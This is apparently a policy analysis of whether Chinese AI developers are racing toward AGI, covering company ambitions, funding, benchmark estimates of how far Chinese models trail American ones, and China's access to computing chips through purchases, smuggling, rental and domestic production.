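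Chinese companies want self-improving AI mostly for commercial reasons. In September, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere published a five-stage road map to it, summarised in CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. In the first stage an AI carries out improvements that engineers have designed, and in the last it keeps refining its own methods of improvement. The researchers expect shorter development cycles, lower costs and an advantage over other developers, but give no timetable.

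These statements show little sign of fear that Americans will reach AGI first. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu are trying to build AGI or something beyond it, but competition at home, the cost of research and curiosity would explain most of their hurry.

### Money and people

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion between them that year (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest just over $53 billion in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. On these figures, each of the four American companies will spend on average about nine times as much in 2026 as Alibaba plans to spend a year. Alibaba will presumably have to spend a good deal more to reach Wu's 20-gigawatt target.

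The revenue gap is just as wide. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that favours slowing AI down if safety requires it. This limits what the Chinese companies can buy. Liang told investors that DeepSeek couldn't afford as much expert-labelled training data as American companies, and that half of its core researchers were labelling data themselves.

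Raising money has become much easier, though. Singer (2025) reported in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* that venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by nearly half in early 2025. It came to $4.7 billion in the second quarter, the lowest in a decade. Zhipu alone raised more than that in September 2026, and it has raised about HK$75.5 billion (nearly $10 billion) since January, including its stock market listing. The comparison is loose because Zhipu sold its shares to public investors, but investors are clearly more willing to put money into Chinese AI than they were. They are also nervous. Zhipu's new shares sold for HK$1,588 each in July and HK$714 in September.

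Chinese companies can't buy all the chips they want, so low spending isn't good evidence of weak ambition. Liang called computing power DeepSeek's biggest constraint, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, and Wu said that supply limited how fast Alibaba's cloud business could grow. Zhipu had spent only about 35% of the money it raised in July by the end of August, yet it went back to investors in September. It explained that computing power takes time to get from contract to operation, although it also described the supply as fairly favourable. Shortages of chips and money both hold these companies back, and it is hard to say how much they would spend otherwise.

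Chinese companies also employ far fewer people. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Qian puts salaries at Chinese labs at roughly an eighth of those at American ones. She cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025.

Several famous researchers have left American companies for Chinese ones. Alibaba hired Hao Zhou from Google DeepMind, and ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a former research vice president there. Tencent is rumoured to have offered Yao, a former OpenAI researcher, 100 million yuan (about $14 million), according to 世界新聞網's *OpenAI前研究員任騰訊高管 今首度公開出席活動*. Chinese companies will match American pay for a few leading researchers, but they have not yet attracted back most of the Chinese researchers working in America.

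### The missing crash programme

A state crash programme for AGI would probably merge teams, concentrate chips and provide most of the funding. China's industry looks more scattered than that. Liang complained that "far too many" Chinese companies were building foundation models (the large general models behind most AI products), while America had perhaps three. He thought this wasted resources and expected thin profits to reduce the number to three or four serious competitors, but didn't suggest that the government would reduce it.

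Chips are also spread across companies. Huawei apparently allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies, according to ChinaTalk's account of the minutes. Liang said DeepSeek needed them less because it could get other chips. Even so, a government that wanted AGI quickly would be more likely to give the scarce chips to one or two teams.

The state does invest in AI. In May, Bloomberg reported that a national AI fund was expected to put about 10 billion yuan into DeepSeek. That would be half of what Liang himself put in, and *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) describes a deal that left him firmly in charge. The state investment seems to conflict with Liang's remark that "the government won't give me a single cent". He was explaining why DeepSeek has to make money, and ChinaTalk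 takes him to mean that nobody would rescue it. China also has a new $138 billion national venture fund, but Chan names robots and other AI in physical machines as one of its key targets.

Chan sees a "Manhattan Project-like" effort in China to build a self-sufficient chip industry. Huawei coordinates much of the work among chip factories and equipment makers, and the government supports companies trying to replace foreign machines. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI at all. That may be too strong, since the Five-Year Plan includes a line about exploring pathways to AGI. The chip programme would also be very useful to a later AGI effort, so it doesn't show that the leadership is indifferent to AGI.

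The state-backed institutes don't appear to be running a crash programme either. Zhu Songchun's institute in Beijing is searching for non-American paradigms. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, also state-backed, helped to write the road map to self-improving AI, but the road map gives no dates and falls well short of a programme with chips and deadlines.

Local leaders court the companies for more ordinary reasons. On October 8, 2026, the Party secretary of Guangdong province visited Tencent's headquarters, where Yao sat beside the company's chairman, Pony Ma, as Ma spoke. A provincial conference the next day promoted AI in advanced manufacturing, according to IT之家's *马化腾带 28 岁青年与广东省委书记黄坤明座谈* (2026).

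### Efficiency, open weights and robots

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that while American companies bet on AGI, Chinese ones compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. They do so partly because they lack chips and money, and partly because government policy favours practical uses. Chan made the same argument in his testimony.

Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only some of a model's parameters for each piece of text and so needs less computing. Quantisation stores a model's numbers less precisely, so the model takes up less memory. Alibaba and the start-up Moonshot AI have gone as far as four-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values. Chan notes that American companies use such methods too, but Chinese companies depend on them more.

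Adoption of Chinese models depends on their open weights. Brookings reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. Chinese companies are also selling phones with AI that can operate other apps, and they are running driverless taxis in a growing number of cities. The robot maker Unitree told investors it had made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

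Brookings uses the word "race" loosely. A company that sells humanoid robots or cheap customer service software is competing for customers, and could keep doing so if both countries stopped training larger models. Efficiency research is different because a company with few chips needs it whatever its goal, and it would also help a serious attempt at AGI. Brookings treats Liang and Wu as exceptions because they talk about AGI. Since then, Zhipu has announced its self-training plan and Yao has called for an AGI organisation, so the exceptions now include four of China's best-known developers.

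The open-weight strategy is harder to reconcile with a race to AGI. DeepSeek earns nothing when someone downloads its model and runs it elsewhere. Its main income comes from businesses that pay to use the models on DeepSeek's servers, and Liang suggested this might bring in a few hundred million dollars in 2026. He expects a price war and says no company will keep most of the profit. Other companies give away models to attract developers, then sell them cloud computing and support.

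Chinese companies' willingness to publish their models today is only moderate evidence that they aren't racing. Liang says DeepSeek will probably keep its most advanced models open, and a company that believed second place was worthless would be unlikely to publish its best work. But a follower gives up less by publishing than a leader would, since the companies ahead of it have less to learn from its models. Free models also put pressure on American companies' prices. Chinese companies might well stop publishing if they took the lead.

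### Release pace and safety work

Chinese companies release models quickly. Zhipu released GLM-5.1 in April 2026 with results from its own tests, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy*. By September, Zhipu was using GLM-5.3-Flash and raising money for the next generation. Alibaba was training Qwen 4 that month and had already announced Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5.

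Tencent's executives feel pressure to move faster on AI. Asked in May whether the company had fallen behind, Ma told shareholders that a year earlier it had thought it was aboard the AI boat, but then found that the boat leaked. He said Tencent now had somewhere to stand, but he wished the boat would go faster.

Chinese companies sometimes clearly react to an American release. After Meta launched a personal AI agent called Muse, Chinese technology groups quickly followed, and Tencent released its own, LightVela, in late September. This is the kind of reaction the fifth test covers, but the companies were competing over a consumer product, so it is weak evidence about whether they would hurry to build AGI for fear of Meta.

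Some Chinese companies have begun to limit what their models can do. When Tencent released its open-weight Hy4 in November 2026, it said it had filtered out training material on developing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses). Moonshot had restricted its newest model's ability to carry out cyberattacks a month earlier, according to The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Tencent also said Hy4's abilities in biology were well below the company's threshold for high risk, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo*.

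Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data makes particular sense for an open-weight model, because once people have downloaded it, its developer can't monitor how they use it or take it back. Someone with enough skill and data could still restore some of that knowledge. Filtering also probably takes a company little time, so these measures don't show that Tencent or Moonshot would delay a strong model for months to make it safer, which would be a much better test of whether they put safety before speed.

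### How Chinese developers see extreme risk

Most people who speak publicly about this are executives and senior scientists. The engineers who would be the first to see a model misbehave may think differently.

On September 17, 2026, days after Amodei had called for a slowdown, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that American companies had so much computing power that they might see risks that Chinese developers could not. Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too, he said, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*. He added that China needed to balance developing AI with managing its risks. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) reports that an Oxford researcher agreed with Xu's premise that Chinese companies cannot yet see these risks.

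Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of AI computing equipment, so Xu has an interest in telling its customers to build more. His argument also has a practical flaw, because a company that waits until it can feel a risk may have very little time to prepare for it. But he didn't say that China must get to AGI before America. He seems to think the danger begins at a level of capability that Chinese companies haven't reached yet. If many developers agree with him, American warnings will have little influence in China until Chinese models start to behave in the same worrying ways.

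Some Chinese researchers, commentators and state media distrust the warnings and suspect that a slowdown would preserve the American lead and leave Chinese companies less chance to catch up, according to CafeF's *Huawei*, which cites Reuters. The argument in Washington is that a slowdown would help China catch up.

Yao sounded much more worried when he spoke in Hong Kong in November. He said that models' abilities in cyberattacks, and soon in biology, would become strong enough to make serious harm entirely possible, and that any company releasing open models had to take this seriously. He was talking mainly about people misusing AI. The road map to self-improving AI comes closer to addressing the fear of losing control, since it calls for developers to verify that each update is safe before deploying it. Liang, who may be the most committed of them all to AGI, apparently never mentioned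 its dangers in four hours with his investors, and none of the published questions were about them.

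## How far Chinese models trail American ones

China's lag is the number of months since the best American models reached the level Chinese models have today. The question for a pause is how long Chinese developers would need to reach today's American level. These two lengths of time differ whenever one side is improving faster than the other.

Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on January 1, 110 on July 1 and 130 on December 31, and the follower's best model reaches 110 on December 31. The follower lags by six months, because the leader scored 110 on July 1. But if the follower gains two points a month, it needs ten more months to reach 130. Researchers can measure the six-month lag, but they have to forecast the ten-month catch-up time, and the forecast depends on what they assume about the follower's chips, its staff and how much it still learns from the leader.

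Even measuring the backward-looking gap takes some judgement, because companies release models at intervals and a new Chinese model seldom matches an American one exactly. Analysts can count from the release of the American model just below it or just above it, or they can draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) prefers trend lines but notes that they hide sudden changes of pace.

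### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from 41 tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index needs many tests because the best models eventually answer nearly every question on an old test correctly, and their scores then no longer show which model is better.

The statistical method comes from education, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies it to AI, estimating a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each test, plus a slope a for how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model's expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should get half the marks. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, because a test's difficulty depends on how capable the models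 that do badly on it are, and a model's capability depends on how hard the tests it does well on are. This lets it compare two models that never took the same test. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the resulting scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

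Such figures are rough, as one model from the data behind that comparison shows. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on December 1, 2025 and scored 144.6. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April with 146.8, which gives a lag of about seven and a half months. But the margin of error on DeepSeek's score runs from 141 to 147. The lag would be about five months at the top of that range and ten or more at the bottom. A change of a month or two in the lag from one Chinese model to the next may therefore be only measurement error.

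Epoch's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average gap of four months, or 8 points, since January. This compares open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States, but the best open-weight models this year have mostly been Chinese. It therefore suggests that the Chinese lag in early 2026 was below its long-run average. It doesn't show that the lag was shrinking, because the same comparison gave three months in October 2025.

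### Tests by the American and British governments

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses similar statistics but chooses its own tests, some of which it keeps private. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own reported results made the model look about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then only two months old.

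The six-month disagreement comes mostly from the choice of tests. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics contests but fell well behind it on tests that DeepSeek had left out of its report. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a set of abstract puzzles that outsiders have mostly not seen, the scores were 46% and 63%, and on hacking challenges they were 32% and 46%.

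CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw the results, so it did not pick the ones on which V4 looked bad. But the lag it found depends partly on its weighting. CAISI counts five fields equally, and V4 was weak in two, hacking and abstract reasoning. Counting only mathematics and science would have given a much shorter lag.

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it equal overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and equal at hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old. Zhipu had rated the model's coding ability higher, between the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, though, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

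Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same two Chinese models on hacking alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models it had tested through most of 2025. The lag depended on the length of the task. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short exercises but nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the result for long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

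### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

After Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, many Americans concluded that China's lag had disappeared. The model ranked third on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat both of them at building web pages in tests by the evaluator Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote in a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI" that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

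scaling01 calculated that K3 lagged by only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index. But agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, so it measures everyday usefulness more than general capability. Moonshot's own list of 35 tests contained none on hacking or biology and little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 still trailed a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

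Using Epoch's first results and Moonshot's own, scaling01 estimated K3's ECI score at about 155.5. That score falls between those of two American models from earlier in the year, which implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The trend lines for the two countries showed a lag of about six months and no point at which China would catch up.

The projected gap was longer. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and scaling01 put its score at about 161. If Moonshot and Zhipu keep improving at their recent rates, they should reach that score around the end of December 2026. Extending the trend for China as a whole gives a date of March 2027. Those dates would be roughly nine to 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, and five to eight months after scaling01 made the forecast in July.

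Government testers also found K3 well behind on hacking. In a joint preliminary assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. In the simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it was already good enough to break into a small, badly defended network.

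By mid-September, K3 had dropped to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

### Results from the autumn of 2026

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the Chinese model had strong abilities of the same kind. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has argued for tighter limits on Chinese access to chips, so it has some interest in warning about such models.

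Epoch's separate index for hacking gives a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That would be early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview but less well or less often.

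In October, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by just 3% on LiveBench, a public set of questions and puzzles, down from 15% earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. Such a percentage can't be converted into months, because scores bunch together near the top of an easy test. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro came within about three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on every mathematics contest but was still eight months behind overall.

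By late November the gap looked wide again. On Artificial Analysis, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models, so these scores are not directly comparable with July's. Tom's Hardware also suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and to American models' outputs, though nobody has yet measured such a lag.

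### What distorts the estimates

A model can score misleadingly well on a public test if its developer trained it for the test or if the questions leaked into its training data. The results for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 look suspicious. It was only about four points behind Opus 4.6 on a well-known public coding test but about 18 points behind on the private PortBench. This doesn't prove that Zhipu trained for the public test, because PortBench may just be better at separating strong models. American companies are also tempted to train for public tests, but if Chinese companies do it more, those tests understate how far Chinese models trail.

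Testers can also underrate a model by running it badly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Zhipu recommends. AISI thinks its setup slightly understates what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

Release dates probably cause a larger error. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. The company announced the model for selected users on April 7, and the public got a comparable one, Fable 5, only in June. Dating the American frontier by public releases therefore places that level of capability more than three months after Anthropic's staff first had it. Chinese companies seem to release their models soon after finishing them. In December a writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that this difference hides about two months of the American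 lead, which would raise Epoch's average from seven months to nine. The estimate is a judgement, and the correction must vary a lot from model to model.

The gap between American companies' released and unreleased models may have been unusually large in the summer of 2026, when the US government was delaying American releases. scaling01 suspects that K3 seemed to catch up mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models. Unreleased models matter more than public ones when deciding whether to pause, because a company can use them to build their successors without selling them.

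Chinese companies might have secret models too. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios in June that it would be "arrogant and foolish" to assume otherwise (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*). Outsiders can't rule this out, but Chinese companies have less computing power than American ones to spare for models that bring in no revenue, and they have strong commercial reasons to release a model that beats their rivals'.

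The gap also varies widely between skills, which a single number doesn't show. Chinese models come closest in school-level contest mathematics, web design and everyday coding. They are further behind in unfamiliar programming tasks, very hard mathematics and long cyberattacks. However, K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. This skill is relevant to recursive self-improvement because it helps researchers run more experiments on the same hardware.

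None of these estimates accounts for cost, and Chinese models are often cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack would cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices. A company choosing a model may care more about price than about a six-month difference in capability.

### Whether the lag has changed since January 2025

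The measurements made during 2026 cover a wide range, even for the same model.

| Chinese model | Source | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | CAISI, from DeepSeek's results | Tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | CAISI | Overall | About 6 |
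| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01 | Estimated ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The lag has probably held roughly steady since January 2025, ranging from about four to eight months on the broader and more careful tests. DeepSeek released R1 that month, about four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering. By the end of 2025 the lag on Epoch's index was about seven months. It seems to have shortened by the summer of 2026 and lengthened again in the autumn. Both changes are within the margin of error, and delayed American releases explain part of the summer's narrowing.

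The strongest case for a shrinking lag comes from hacking, where AISI used its own tests in both years and found a clear improvement. But AISI warns that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware report, gives another short estimate, from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla calculated a gap of 4.4 months in September from data on how long a task AI models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its figure compares open models with closed ones.

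The consulting firm SemiAnalysis makes a good case that China so often appears to have caught up because Chinese companies close the gap on one generation of tests while American companies open a new gap elsewhere. For example, DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, but OpenAI had already released o1-preview in September, and people soon needed harder tests to see the difference.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If American models now improve more in six months than they used to in a year, a Chinese model with the same six-month lag is further behind in ability than before. scaling01 estimated in July that Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year, Zhipu 16 and Moonshot 14.

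### What the lag can show about racing

A short lag is compatible with ordinary commercial competition, because a company that only wants customers also has a strong reason to stay close to the best product.

A long lag is equally poor evidence that China isn't racing. If Chinese models fall nine months behind this winter because their developers can't rent enough chips, those developers may still be trying as hard as ever, or harder.

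The lag bears more directly on whether China could be first if the United States slowed, but even there it has had surprisingly little influence on the American debate. Qian points out that Chinese models have consistently been months behind in evaluations, yet people still believe China is catching up or winning, partly because they treat its electricity supply, engineers and many users as signs that its models are ahead. She asked several people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and none had a clear answer.

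## How much computing power China can get

Chinese developers can adopt a published idea within weeks, but they still need chips to run experiments, train models and serve them to users. A company that is short of chips has to cut back on at least one of these. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, told a summit at Tsinghua University that American labs have ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

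More researchers would only partly make up for this. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, modelled what would happen if the supply of first-rate researchers grew a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same. In its model, progress sped up only 25-fold, because the researchers had to wait for chips to test their ideas.

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and a chip that calculates twice as fast counts as two. In April 2026 two ChinaTalk writers estimated China's total without telling each other their results. One, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, added up chip supplies and got about 2.7 million. The other estimated how much compute Chinese AI services need and got 2.8 million, though he warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

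In October the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, estimated the total at 4.6 million and projected that it would reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). About 1 million of the 4.6 million were rented abroad, and roughly a fifth of the total was smuggled. The remaining 2.6 million or so were bought legally by Chinese companies or made in China.

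Chinese figures roughly agree. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ* (2026) reports a domestic capacity of 2,592 exaflops at the end of September. If that is 16-bit performance, as in earlier Chinese statistics, it equals about 2.6 million H100s. The match is encouraging but could be luck, because an official count would presumably miss smuggled chips and exclude rented ones.

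### Legal sales and Beijing's reluctance

For years Nvidia sold China chips that it had slowed down to stay within American limits. About a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, mostly two of these slowed-down models, the H800 and the H20, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). In 2025 the number was about 2.2 million, according to a Chinese count in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

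Legal sales collapsed in 2026, even though Washington had just agreed to allow sales of a much better chip. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which matches the H100's calculating speed and has more memory. Chinese officials then told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). By May, the US Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but they held back after guidance from Beijing. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reports that Beijing wanted to help its own chipmakers and feared hidden vulnerabilities in the American chips.

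Beijing admitted the first small deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips in August, to ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) says that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips, while about 600,000 were held in Hong Kong without permission to enter. Admitting all 600,000 would add compute equal to about 13% of IFP's total for China.

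China's government has left 600,000 good chips in storage to protect Huawei's sales, which is some of the best evidence that it is not racing to AGI. If it thought a few months might decide the contest, it would probably use them. It might still want to win a longer contest, in which a domestic chip industry matters more than next year's models. It also hasn't stopped Chinese companies from renting better chips abroad, so it doesn't seem indifferent to their progress.

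Chinese companies also get computing power legally from ordinary graphics cards. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia cards made for gaming and design, because these fall just below the American export limits.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI searched indictments and investigative reports for missing or diverted chips and found evidence of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the total was between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the compute China had then.

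Trade statistics also point to large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Enforcement can reduce smuggling. After Malaysia began to require export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours.

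Renting is easier because the chips don't have to enter China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rented the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s abroad in November 2026, about as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. That was about a fifth of all their compute but a third of what they could use to train the most advanced models, since rented chips tend to sit in larger clusters. The estimate is uncertain. In April, ChinaTalk had put the rented share of all Chinese compute at more than a third.

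Most of these data centres are in Southeast Asia, especially the Malaysian state of Johor. According to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia can't legally sell these chips to China, so the companies must have rented or smuggled them.

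### Chips made in China

Production of Huawei's Ascend chips and their Chinese rivals runs into trouble at several stages.

The first is lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the American and Dutch governments have kept these machines out of China since 2019. SMIC, the state-backed company that manufactures most of Huawei's chips, has to use older, slower and less precise equipment.

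Older equipment also lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. In mid-2025 Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's yield below 50%, compared with 90% for chips of the same generation at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. At a yield of 45%, SMIC would have to make twice as many chips as TSMC to get the same number that work.

Memory is probably the tightest constraint now. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of very fast memory that feed data to the processor. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Of the AI chips Huawei made in 2026, 16% had Chinese memory. The rest used stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes.

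Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, seems to be less of a problem. The market research firm TrendForce thinks China's packaging industry is maturing, and CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) identifies lithography equipment and memory as the hard bottlenecks.

A finished chip also needs software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, which Nvidia has improved for well over 15 years. Huawei's alternative, CANN, dates from 2019, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. Many Chinese companies have therefore used Huawei chips to run trained models and saved their Nvidia chips for training. Huawei sends engineers to large customers to help them convert their programs. DeepSeek is now moving its software to CANN, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. This obstacle may therefore shrink faster than the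 manufacturing ones.

Counts of Chinese chips can mislead because each does less work than an American one. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025, Tom's Hardware reports. Its 910C chip performs 752 trillion 16-bit calculations a second and an H100 performs 989 trillion. If all 812,000 were 910Cs, they equalled:

812,000 × 752 ÷ 989 ≈ 617,000 H100s

The older 910B is half as fast as the 910C, so if Huawei shipped only 910Bs, a year's shipments would equal about 309,000 H100s. The higher figure of 617,000 is generous, because DeepSeek found that the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance in practice, which would reduce the total to about 487,000. Huawei's whole year of shipments equals at most 244,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips from 2025, each of which performs 2,500 trillion calculations a second.

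TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made some of those chips. By one estimate, it unknowingly made more than 2 million processors for Huawei front companies after the controls began. Huawei can't easily replace that stock.

Forecasts of Chinese chip production in 2026 differ widely. According to testimony by David Feith, published by the Hudson Institute, IFP expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. That is 1% to 2% of American output, and perhaps less than Huawei shipped in 2025. Epoch AI puts Huawei at under 4% of Nvidia's output, and thinks this could fall to about 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026, but it includes every Chinese company and counts units rather than computing power.

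### Export controls from 2022 to December 2026

The U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them in October 2022, and tightened both limits a year later. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains.

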